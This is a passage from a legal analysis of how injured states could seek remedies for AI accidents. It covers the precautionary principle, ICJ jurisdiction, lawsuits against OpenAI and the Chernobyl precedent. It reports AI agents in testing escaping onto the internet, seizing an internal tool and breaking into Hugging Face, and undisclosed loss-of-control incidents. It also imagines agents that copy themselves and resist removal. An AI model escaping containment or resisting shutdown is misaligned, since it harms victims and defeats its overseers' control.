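The most obvious weakness in the article's argument is the legal status of precaution, though the article fairly records much of the contrary authority. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. Even the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, one of the principle's stronger supporters,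 described only a "trend" in 2011 towards making it customary law.

A forgoing state could avoid much of this dispute by arguing that precaution is part of the no-harm principle, which would spare it from proving that precaution exists as a separate rule. It could rely on the same chamber, which treated precaution as part of due diligence, and on the ICJ, which has agreed that a careful state may not ignore plausible signs of danger. It would still need to show that the no-harm principle covers AI.

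The right to life raises a different problem for B because its people live outside A. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the view that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights was much more restrictive in 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries. In earlier cases on policing, it had also asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate" risk to a particular person, a test that does not fit the risk of extinction well.

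The probability of a catastrophe is also disputed. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That survey predates most of the systems now in use, and it measured whether researchers found such a catastrophe plausible, not how likely they thought it was. The article treats general expert agreement that the risk is above zero as enough, but that reasoning would apply equally to negligible risks. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which is fewer than many ordinary industries cause. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million. No court could choose between those figures with any confidence, and what it should require of a government depends heavily on the choice.

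John McGinnis, whom the article quotes, argues that governments should wait until they know more before regulating AI, because its benefits are certain and its existential risks are not. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They also warn that proof may come too late. Their reply is a good reason to investigate and take low-cost precautions now. It is a weaker reason to stop AI development, because the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures.

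Finally, the frontier state could say that it already takes as much care as it reasonably can, since its own people would die too. Britain made a similar argument after the American Civil War, when the United States claimed damages for Confederate warships, including the *Alabama*, built in British ports. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the International Law Commission, the arbitrators were concerned about this national standard and seem to have preferred the American definition, which required care in proportion to what is at stake.

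The argument from shared danger also has a practical weakness. A frontier state gets most of the profit and power from AI, so it may accept a risk that a forgoing state would refuse. Even if the frontier state is also in danger, it has no right to risk other people's lives.

The argument from extinction is therefore strong enough to support a duty to study the risk and regulate frontier developers, but a court probably would not order a halt on that basis. The prospect of compensation does not strengthen the argument, because nobody would be left to pay or claim it after an extinction.

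### The parallel with solar geoengineering

Lawyers are having much the same argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. One state could do this alone, and it could disrupt the monsoon in others. No treaty deals with it specifically, and no state has yet deployed it.

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, describes three ways to read the duty to prevent harm. The strictest would forbid deployment unless harm to other states could be ruled out. A more moderate reading would permit it subject to safeguards, such as impact assessments and full disclosure. The weakest would only require states to limit and repair the side effects. Sulyok sees strong arguments for treating deployment as unlawful, and rejects the weakest reading because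 the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened.

But Sulyok also concedes that no judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty without material harm. The road case looks like an exception unless one counts the duty to assess separately from the duty to prevent, as the ICJ seems to have done.

The case for a ban is weaker for AI than for spraying particles into the stratosphere. A state that sprays them means to change the climate, and by some projections harm to other countries would be unavoidable. An AI company does not intend its agents to escape, and most agents never will. The moderate reading fits AI better because it allows the activity but requires the state to look for the danger and disclose it.

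Sulyok points out that, under the law of treaties, states cannot impose obligations on a third state without its consent. This would apply directly to AI. If the frontier states agreed among themselves to tolerate a certain level of AI risk, they would still owe the duty of prevention to all other states.

The geoengineering debate also shows that states tend at present to fight such disputes in diplomatic forums. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly support further research, and withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. Those countries did not have to prove harm or find a court with jurisdiction. Forgoing states could use the same kind of collective pressure, although a frontier state can train a model without a UN resolution.

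### The strongest claim today

If B went to court now, its best claim would be that A had allowed a dangerous AI project to start without a proper assessment of the risk to other countries. B should choose a specific project, such as a test in which agents practise breaking into computers and might reach the internet, a danger that has been public knowledge since July 2026. B would still have to show that the harm abroad could be significant, and would need evidence of what the agents could do as well as what they had done so far.

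A would probably offer the company's safety framework and test reports as evidence, but these may focus on much larger disasters, as the statutes do. A search of old records after an accident would come too late to count, as Costa Rica's later studies did. A's best defence would be that the ICJ has developed the duty to assess risk in cases about environmental damage and has never applied it to software.

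Even if B won, A might not have to do much. The ICJ lets each state decide what an assessment should contain, and a preliminary check may be enough if the state carries it out honestly and finds no significant risk. B would most likely receive a declaration, as Nicaragua did. But A would then have to look for the danger before its next project, and if it found one, A would find it much harder to justify not telling B.

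B would have a stronger claim if A had publicly promised to assess such projects and share the results. The ruling on France's statements would then apply, and B would not need to prove that customary law covers AI. The White House Accord is not such a promise, because it contains no commitment by the United States to other states.

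## Where could an injured state bring a claim, and what could it obtain?

State B can have a good claim against state A and still find no court to hear it. International courts decide only disputes that both states have agreed to submit, and most of the states that lead in AI have given no general agreement in advance. The lawsuits that followed the 2026 incidents have so far been against companies in American courts.

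### Who may complain

Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state counts as injured if the other state owed it the obligation individually. The no-harm principle creates this kind of obligation between two countries, so if country A's poor oversight let an AI agent disable country B's hospitals, B could hold A responsible as an injured state. If A owed the duty to many states, B would normally have to show that the breach "specially affects" it. For example, an oil slick on the high seas specially affects a country whose beaches it reaches.

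Article 48 also lets uninjured states bring a claim when the duty protects a common interest. In 2012 the ICJ upheld Belgium's right to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture. None of the alleged victims had been Belgian when the alleged torture took place, but the court held that every party to the Convention against Torture has an interest in the others' compliance. In 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention for the same reason, although the alleged victims, the Rohingya, had no particular link with The Gambia.

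A state in Belgium's position can demand that the breach stop, and it can seek reparation for the victims but not for itself. This kind of claim would probably not help after most AI accidents. Both cases relied on a treaty in which all the parties had made the same promise, and no such treaty covers AI accidents. In its climate opinion the court also recognised a customary duty that each state owes to all others, but it did so because all states share the atmosphere. An AI agent that breaks into one hospital group harms one country. There would be a stronger case for a duty owed to all states if a system copied itself across the internet and resisted removal.

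When the victim is a person or company, the victim's state can take up the claim as its own, a practice called diplomatic protection. A company generally has the nationality of the country under whose law it is incorporated. In Barcelona Traction (1970), the ICJ would not let Belgium claim for the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company.

The victim must normally try the courts of the responsible state first. The ILC's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception for victims who had no relevant connection with that state, and the commentary gives cross-border pollution as an example. A patient in B who had never dealt with A's company should qualify for the exception, but a hospital that had bought the company's software might have to spend years in A's courts. If the harm falls on the government itself, as it did on Services Australia, the government can claim at once.

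### Who has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction?

States can consent to a case at the ICJ by special agreement, by treaty or by a general declaration under Article 36 of the court's statute, which Tomuschat (2019) discusses in detail. A state that makes a declaration accepts in advance that other states with declarations may sue it, subject to any exceptions. According to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*, 75 states had declarations in force after Iceland made one in February 2026.

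The United States, China and France have no declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States announced in October 1985 that it was withdrawing its declaration, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way. France ended its declaration in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests. In 1972 the government in Beijing refused to recognise the declaration its predecessor had made in 1946, and it has not made a new one.

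Britain has a declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, but it could easily avoid a claim. Suppose an agent in the British government's July test had damaged servers in Germany, which also has a declaration. Under the text on the Court's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) page, Germany would have to give Britain six months' written notice before bringing a claim. Britain may add exceptions with immediate effect, so it could use those six months to exclude disputes about AI. Canada adopted a similar arrangement in 2023.

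The British declaration also excludes any country that is or has been a member of the Commonwealth, which rules out Australia, India, Kenya and dozens of others. A state can sue Britain only if it has had its own declaration for at least 12 months, so Iceland could not sue before late February 2027. Britain changed its terms after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, and the minister referred to that case when telling parliament about the amendment (Duncan, 2017, *International Court of Justice*).

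B could file a case without A's prior consent and invite A to accept the court's jurisdiction. France accepted when Djibouti sued it in 2006. B could also persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the court for an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu and its allies did on climate change. No single state can block such a request, but the court could not award B anything in an advisory opinion.

### Could an existing treaty reach an AI accident?

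Many treaties let one party take another to the ICJ or to arbitration, but only over that treaty's own rules. A few could cover part of an AI accident:

- The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory settlement of disputes over marine pollution. If an agent disabled a tanker's navigation and the ship spilled its oil, a coastal state could argue that the agent's home state had failed to prevent pollution. China, Britain and France are parties, but the United States is not.
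- Under its 1954 friendship treaty with Germany, the United States must protect German companies' property on its territory, and Germany can take disputes to the ICJ. A German firm whose records an agent deleted from a server in Virginia might fit. A hospital in Munich probably would not.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, also provides for arbitration and then the ICJ. Its offences require intent, so it fits accidents badly, and states may opt out of the clause on disputes.

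Aviation treaties have served a similar purpose. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, apparently mistaking it for a fighter, and killed 290 people. Iran sued under two aviation treaties, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. The two states settled in 1996, before the court had decided whether the treaties covered the claim, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The pending case may have strengthened Iran's bargaining position.

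A forgoing state should not rely on these clauses staying in place. In 2005 the United States left the protocol that had allowed Germany and Mexico to sue it over the treatment of their arrested citizens. In 2018 it announced that it would end its friendship treaty with Iran, hours after the court had ordered provisional measures under it.

### Arbitration and the absent state

Two states can always create a tribunal for a single dispute, as the United States and Canada did for the Trail smelter. They choose the arbitrators, the questions and the law, and can keep sensitive evidence confidential. That might suit an AI case, because A would not want to publish its companies' security weaknesses. But A has to agree, and after a serious accident it may see little reason to.

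Some states involved in an accident may accept a court's jurisdiction while others do not. In the Monetary Gold case of 1954, Italy sued France, Britain and the United States over gold that had belonged to Albania's national bank. The ICJ refused to decide the case because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania, which was absent, had wronged Italy. In 1995 it also refused to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor, because that claim depended on the lawfulness of Indonesia's conduct.

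The rule does not always block a case against one of several states that share the blame. Nauru sued Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate, although Britain and New Zealand had administered the island jointly with Australia. The court allowed the case to proceed in 1992 because it could judge Australia without first deciding whether the other two had broken the law. Australia settled the following year.

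Suppose an American company's agent runs on servers in the Netherlands and disables B's hospitals. B could sue the Netherlands for ignoring a warning, because that would be the Netherlands' own failure. B could not ask the court to hold the Netherlands responsible for helping the United States to break the law, because the court would then have to judge the United States, which is not a party to the case. B may therefore be able to sue only the state that hosts the data centre, even if the more serious failure was in the company's home country.

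### Suing the other government at home

B's national courts would be of little use against A, because states are generally immune from each other's courts. Many countries make an exception for physical harm on their own territory. Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act allows claims over death, injury or damage to tangible property, but only if the act or omission happened in Australia. The files on the Medicare portal are not tangible property, and any failure by American regulators happened in the United States.

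US courts have been similarly strict when the roles were reversed. An American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia for allegedly infecting a home computer with spyware. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld Ethiopia's immunity because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad.

Australians could not easily sue the US government in US courts either. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many negligence claims against the government, excludes claims for injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the mistake was made in Washington.

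### The suits against OpenAI

A private developer does not have a state's immunity, and suing it avoids having to attribute its conduct to a government. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

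As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, the complaint relies on a Californian computer crime law that forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission". It also relies on a newer rule, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That rule would be useful to a foreign victim, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and that question may decide the case.

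The complaint uses the sequence of events to try to show what OpenAI knew. It alleges that agents under test had found a way onto the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. On 10 July, the agents began using leaked credentials against Hugging Face. If a court accepts those dates, OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the break-in was a complete surprise.

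LASST's weakest point is probably its standing to sue. It was not a victim, so it bases its standing on the dozens of hours it says its staff lost briefing officials and the public about the incident. It is asking for an injunction and legal fees, but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had decided not to sue. La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that a start-up of 200 people had neither the money nor the time. This is only partly convincing, because investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023, and by September Fortune (2026) had reported its sale to Nvidia for $13 billion.

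Delangue instead asked OpenAI for the complete traces of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers working on defences, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026) that the traces would show whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake. A foreign government would need the same records to prove causation.

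On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same incident. Agence France-Presse's *La Californie attaque OpenAI en justice pour défaut de sécurisation* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the danger to the public gave the state a right to sue even though Hugging Face had chosen not to. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares.

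Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, more than 50 incidents remain unpublished, and other governments cannot tell whether any of them happened in their countries.

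The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted, for example, each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. Foreign victims would receive none of the penalties, but an order requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor test agents would protect them too.

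OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. The suit could help the United States under international law, because it shows an American authority enforcing the law against a developer. But B could use any evidence the suit produces.

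Four nonprofits have gone further than California. According to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November to freeze frontier development, citing catastrophic risks as well as cyberattacks. Their suit is close to the claim for risk a forgoing state would like to bring.

One foreign public authority has already sued OpenAI in California, though not over a runaway agent. The Canadian province of British Columbia filed the case in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages for its recovery costs and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

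Before the suit, OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Access to those documents could be worth more than the damages to a government that has suffered an AI accident and cannot see the logs.

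### What a court could order

If B managed to bring A before an international court and won, A would first have to end any continuing breach, for example by ordering the company to shut the agent down. B could also ask for guarantees that the breach would not happen again. When Germany sued the United States over two German brothers whom Arizona had executed, the ICJ held in 2001 that an apology was not enough. It accepted that an American programme to teach local officials their duties towards arrested foreigners met Germany's request for a general assurance. Here, A might similarly promise to inspect test environments before use.

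B could obtain reparation in three forms. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation where that is possible and not wildly disproportionate. A might have to get the company to return copies of deleted records, erase stolen data and identify compromised passwords. Compensation covers financial loss that restitution cannot repair, including lost profits if B can prove them. It is not meant to punish, so A's recklessness would not entitle B to more. Satisfaction covers injury that cannot be measured in money.

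B's own mistakes can reduce its compensation. If B's hospitals kept no backups, or its officials ignored a warning for nine days, A could argue that B contributed to the damage.

### What Costa Rica received for its wetland

The ICJ's first award for environmental damage shows how modest compensation can be. In the 2015 judgment in which it criticised Costa Rica for failing to assess its road, the court also found that Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops on Costa Rican territory. The two countries could not agree on a sum, so the court set one in February 2018.

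Nicaragua had removed almost 300 trees and cleared about six hectares of vegetation. Costa Rica valued what the wetland had provided, such as timber, clean air, soil and protection from floods, and calculated most of these losses over 50 years, for a total of about $2.8 million. Nicaragua instead used the cost of protecting a similar area until the land recovered, which it estimated at no more than about $35,000.

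The court accepted that damage to nature is compensable in itself, but found neither method satisfactory. It doubted that every loss would last 50 years and assessed the wetland as a whole. Citing Trail Smelter, it held that uncertainty about the extent of damage does not rule out an award. The result was:

| Item | Award |
|---|---:|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $120,000.00 |
| Restoration of the wetland | $2,708.39 |
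| Costa Rica's expenses | $236,032.16 |
| Interest on those expenses | $20,150.04 |
| Total | $378,890.59 |

Costa Rica had asked for about $6.7 million before interest and received less than 6% of that. Nicaragua paid within weeks. The court allowed expenses such as flights and satellite images to inspect the damage. It generally refused to cover officials' regular salaries, because Costa Rica would have paid them anyway.

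That distinction would matter after an AI accident, when much of the cost is staff time. If B spent $4 million on outside engineers and $3 million on the normal wages of its own technicians, it could expect to recover at most the $4 million. Australia's rapid review and taskforce would raise the same difficulty. The court's willingness to estimate might help B with losses that have no market price, such as cancelled treatment, but B would still have to prove that the agent caused them.

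Some awards have been larger. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, but that was for an invasion and years of occupation, and Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

Even a binding judgment may bring the injured state nothing. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 without receiving any compensation.

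### Pressure without a court

If B cannot bring its claim to court, it can pressure A directly. Unfriendly but lawful acts, known as retorsion, need no legal justification. B could stop buying A's AI services for government use or cancel a joint research programme.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally break B's obligations to A, but that the law excuses because A broke the law first. For example, B might suspend a commitment to let A's cloud companies operate freely in its market. B must first give A notice, ask it to comply and offer to negotiate, although B may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury, and reversible as far as possible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and B must end them once A has met its obligations.

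These limits make countermeasures risky after an accident. Countermeasures are lawful only if A actually committed a breach, and B bears the risk of being wrong. If A had supervised the company carefully, B's response would be the only unlawful act in the dispute. B would therefore need evidence about A's oversight just after the accident, when it would have the least. A small state that restricts American or Chinese AI services may also hurt its own economy more than theirs.

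### Switching off a runaway agent abroad

Suppose an agent is still disabling hospitals in B, and B's engineers have traced it to a server in state C. C has done nothing wrong, so B cannot take countermeasures against C. Breaking into the server to stop the agent might violate C's sovereignty. B's best defence would be necessity, which Hungary pleaded unsuccessfully in its dispute over dams on the Danube.

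B would find it easier to plead necessity than Hungary did because the harm has already started. But B's action must not seriously damage an essential interest of C, and B cannot plead necessity if it helped create the situation, for example by deploying the agent itself.

Whether B can plead necessity will often depend on whether it has another way to protect itself. If C has a duty officer who can have the server disconnected within 20 minutes, B must call that officer. If nobody answers and patients are at risk, B has a strong argument for a narrow operation against that server alone. Germany and the Netherlands both accept that necessity can justify some cyber operations.

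The *Torrey Canyon* incident is a loose physical precedent. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged oil tanker ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the episode in its commentary on necessity.

The precedent is limited because the shipowner had already abandoned the wreck, whereas a server usually holds other people's data. B might owe compensation for what it destroyed, even if necessity excused the intrusion. Necessity would not justify an armed attack on a data centre in C, because it cannot excuse a breach of the ban on aggression.

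### Australia's options

For the Medicare breach, the options look roughly like this, with the most readily available first:

| Option | What Australia would need | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Press OpenAI directly | OpenAI's cooperation | The agent's logs, an outside audit, perhaps a payment |
| Raise it with Washington | A political decision | An explanation, regret, better warning in future |
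| Act under Australian law | A law that fits the breach | Conditions on business in Australia, perhaps penalties |
| Sue OpenAI in California | Evidence of knowledge and loss | Its costs, documents, an injunction |
| Seek an advisory opinion | Votes in the UN General Assembly | An authoritative but non-binding answer |
| Take countermeasures | Proof of a US breach | Leverage, at considerable cost |
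| Go to the ICJ or arbitration | US consent | A binding ruling, probably with little money |

OpenAI has already apologised and promised a task force, so Australia has some cooperation to build on. The logs are probably the most valuable thing Australia could ask for. The United States might answer an ally's inquiry even while denying that it owed anything. Existing Australian law may not fit an unintended intrusion well, and a new statute would mainly help with future accidents.

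A lawsuit in California is the most promising way to recover money. The computer crime law that LASST invoked lets a computer's owner claim the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. Services Australia had to do something similar after OpenAI's email. A court would have to decide whether the law protects a server in Australia and whether OpenAI acted knowingly. The sum might not justify an expensive lawsuit against a company that Australia also wants as a partner. But the law allows three years from the discovery of the damage to sue, so Australia could probably wait until September 2029 and first see how LASST and California fare.

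## Why did no state seek compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl?

Australia can wait before making a claim, but the precedent is discouraging. In July 1986 Britain told the Soviet Union that it reserved the right to claim for damage from Chernobyl, but it never did. No other state made a claim either, although fallout had reached farms across much of Europe and its source was not in doubt.

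### The accident and the missing warning

Chernobyl was a Soviet nuclear power station in Ukraine. According to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987), technicians there wanted to find out how long the fourth reactor would keep producing electricity after an unexpected power cut. They switched off the emergency cooling, which Soviet safety rules forbade, removed all but a few of the control rods and blocked signals that might have shut the reactor down. They began the experiment at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, and explosions soon blew the roof off. The reactor had no containment structure to keep the radioactive material in, and the fire burned or smouldered for at least a week.

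The first sign abroad came on 28 April, when a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm. Sweden checked its own plant, then found high readings at monitoring stations across the country. According to Stichting Laka, a Dutch foundation that documents nuclear energy, Moscow denied that there had been an accident, then admitted it six hours later without giving details. History Ireland's *USSR government response* notes that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about it publicly until 14 May.

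Ukraine's prime minister later said that officials in Moscow had not understood how serious the accident was until 28 April. Malone is sceptical, since they should not have needed two days to see that an explosion that took the roof off a reactor was serious. What the officials knew matters in law because Albania's duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case depended on what it knew.

### What it cost other countries

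The worst damage was in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, which then belonged to one state and so could not claim against each other. Outside the Soviet Union, most of the measurable loss fell on farmers and herders:

- Sweden received about 5% of all the radioactive caesium released, and Kyiv Post reports that no country outside the Soviet Union suffered worse consequences. Seven years later the government was again compensating reindeer herders, after 2,700 carcasses exceeded the legal limit, according to The Independent's *Damaged deer*.
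- Britain restricted about 10,000 farms in 1986 and 1987. Bellona, an environmental organisation, reports an estimate of £13 million for compensation to sheep farms. Welsh farmers alone had received over £8.9 million by 1998, according to Brady (1998), in *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*.
- In West Germany about 300,000 people claimed compensation from their own government, which had estimated in May 1986 that the damage might run into billions.
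- Italian farmers said in May that they were losing $3.3 million a day. Austrian farmers asked their own government for nearly $5.5 million.
- Poland lost about $1 million in May because the European Community had banned its food.

The last three items come largely from press reports that Malone collected in the first months. They mix estimates, demands and payments, so adding them up would be meaningless. Some losses lasted much longer than anyone could have known in 1986. The Swedish Radiation Protection Institute (1996) estimated that caesium in sheep on undisturbed land would take about 13 years to fall by half, and Britain lifted its last sheep controls only in 2012.

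### What governments told Moscow

West Germany came closest to making a claim. On 5 May it announced a group to study whether it could seek compensation. According to Malone, it demanded later that month that the Soviet Union pay for West German farmers' losses, because West German law required the government to compensate them. It never brought a case. Swedish officials studied whether they could sue Moscow but thought it unlikely.

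Britain responded more formally. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of parliament, the government was studying a possible claim on 1 July and promised to reserve all its rights. The Foreign Secretary then told a visiting Soviet official the same. On 10 July, Britain formally reserved its right to claim for its own losses and those of its citizens, but a minister told parliament that any claim would have to wait until the government had assessed the full damage. Margaret Thatcher referred to that answer in December 1988, when an MP wanted her to raise compensation with Gorbachev, and another minister repeated it in October 1989. Hansard records that Britain had received no compensation by 1991.

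The Soviet Union maintained that it owed other European countries no compensation for damage to agriculture. Its officials blamed the media, consumers and foreign governments for overreacting. Yet at about the same time, in June 1986, Gorbachev proposed that the leading nuclear powers agree to provide medical care, housing and financial help to accident victims.

### No treaty and no court

In Hansard (1996), a minister explained that Britain had not sought compensation because it had been "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims". The minister also said that the Soviet Union had not joined the conventions on liability for nuclear damage.

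The two main conventions on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention, both made the operator of a nuclear plant liable to victims. Most of western Europe belonged to the Paris Convention. The Vienna Convention had only ten members in 1988, and Yugoslavia was the only European country on the list published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would therefore have done little for Sweden or Britain, which were outside it. Even among the victims it covered, only a small number would probably have received money, according to a volume that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency produced for the accident's twentieth anniversary.

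The treaties did leave a gap, but the British answer described it too narrowly. The victims' governments had no treaty that required the Soviet state itself to pay for the damage. Such a treaty existed for objects launched into space, and the Soviet Union had paid Canada under it a few years earlier for contamination from a satellite.

States also had no court in which to sue. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported in May 1986 that the Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If it had lost a case there, it could have vetoed enforcement in the UN Security Council.

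Private claimants sued in their own countries' courts and met the obstacles Malone had predicted. In *Garden Contamination Case (1)*, heard in 1987, West German judges had to consider how to serve a writ on the Soviet Union and whether its ambassador could be the defendant. A second German case, *Garden Contamination Case (2)* (1989), concerned whether producing nuclear energy was a sovereign activity, which would allow the Soviet Union to plead immunity. In the *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), an Austrian resident claimed for damage to health, and the issues included whether the Soviet embassy and cultural institute were immune from seizure.

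The lack of a court explains why no government sued, but not why none claimed compensation, since a government can present a claim through its embassy and negotiate. In 1954, fallout from an American nuclear test in the Pacific injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States paid Japan $2 million without a court order and without admitting liability.

### Was the Soviet Union at fault?

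Lawyers disagreed in 1986 about what a victim would have to prove. Malone found three possible standards in the law of the time. A state might be strictly liable for any harm from an exceptionally dangerous activity, liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, or liable once the pollution exceeded what a neighbour could reasonably be expected to endure. Malone thought strict liability was the best rule for nuclear power but the one least clearly established in existing law.

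The Los Angeles Times reported the same disagreement. Phillip Trimble of UCLA said that, outside specific treaties, no country had been held responsible for pollution across a border. Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University argued that general international law required a state to give other countries timely notice of such an accident. Two years later, Sands's *Chernobyl* (1988) still called for clarifying what states owed one another when they ran nuclear plants.

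This uncertainty is unlikely to have decided the matter, because the facts counted heavily against the Soviet Union. The state ran the plant, so it could not shift responsibility to a private company. Soviet technicians had broken the state's own safety rules, and a foreign ministry spokesman admitted in July that they had conducted the experiment "without the necessary precautions". Malone considered the missing containment structure and the poor backup system relatively strong evidence of negligence in any country.

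The Peace Palace Library's *30 years after Chernobyl* explains that before 1986, international rules on nuclear safety were mostly technical recommendations, which were not binding unless a treaty or national law adopted them. The Soviet Union could therefore have answered a claim by saying it had broken no binding safety standard, but this defence would have been weak because Soviet rules themselves prohibited the experiment at Chernobyl.

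A separate claim for the late warning would have been worth less, because it could have covered only the losses that an earlier warning would have prevented. Two more days of warning might have allowed farmers in Sweden to keep cows indoors and officials to prepare advice, but the caesium would still have fallen on the hills where sheep and reindeer grazed.

### Losses that governments chose

The Soviet argument about overreaction had some force, as Malone shows with the example of Welsh farmers. A farmer whose lambs were contaminated had suffered property damage and could probably have recovered compensation, but compensation was much less certain for a farmer who suffered only economic loss because a general ban stopped him selling clean lambs. Malone adds that a court might have treated the British government, rather than the radiation, as the cause of the economic loss.

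Governments also disagreed about what was safe. In 1987 Sweden allowed the sale of reindeer meat with up to 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while Norway allowed 6,000. A carcass measuring 3,000 could therefore be sold in Norway but not in Sweden. If Sweden had claimed compensation for it, the Soviet Union could have asked why it should pay for a loss that resulted from Sweden's stricter limit.

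Malone answers that quarantines are a foreseeable result of a nuclear accident. That seems right for most of the early bans. Governments had little information in the first days, partly because the Soviet government had given them so little, and they could not reasonably wait for perfect measurements before restricting milk. A tribunal might have reduced the compensation for bans that were too broad or lasted too long, but it would have had no reason to reject a claim for plainly contaminated meat.

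Difficulty in measuring the loss is not a convincing explanation for Britain either. The government had said it would assess the damage before claiming, and by the 1990s it knew quite well what it had paid its farmers. The small size of the bill may have mattered more. £13 million was a large sum for hill farmers but very little for a government that had to deal with Moscow on nuclear weapons.

### The fear of being next

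Many of the governments that might have claimed had reactors of their own, and commentators often suppose that they feared setting a precedent. The most direct evidence of such a fear concerns acid rain. In June 1986, according to a press report that Malone cites, Britain's agriculture minister said that the government was considering a claim but was hesitant because Scandinavian countries might then claim from Britain for acid rain. Emissions from British power stations were damaging Scandinavian lakes, much as fumes from the smelter at Trail had damaged farms in Washington State.

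British officials were nervous about their own reactors too. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Disasters (Chernobyl)* (2017), an index to the prime minister's declassified file, lists the chief scientific adviser's advice on 3 May to avoid saying that a similar accident could not happen in Britain. On the same day Walter Marshall, the head of the state electricity generator, described the refuelling of some British reactors as "comparable in concept". But these entries are about what ministers should tell the public and do not mention compensation.

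Fear of setting a precedent probably explains some of Britain's caution, but it cannot explain why every state held back. Austria and Norway made no claim either, though neither had much to fear from a rule that made states pay for reactor accidents. Austrian voters had rejected their country's only nuclear power station in 1978, before it opened, and Norway had never built one. Norway would also have welcomed a precedent for claims over the acid rain that was killing its lakes.

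### What the Soviet Union could offer instead

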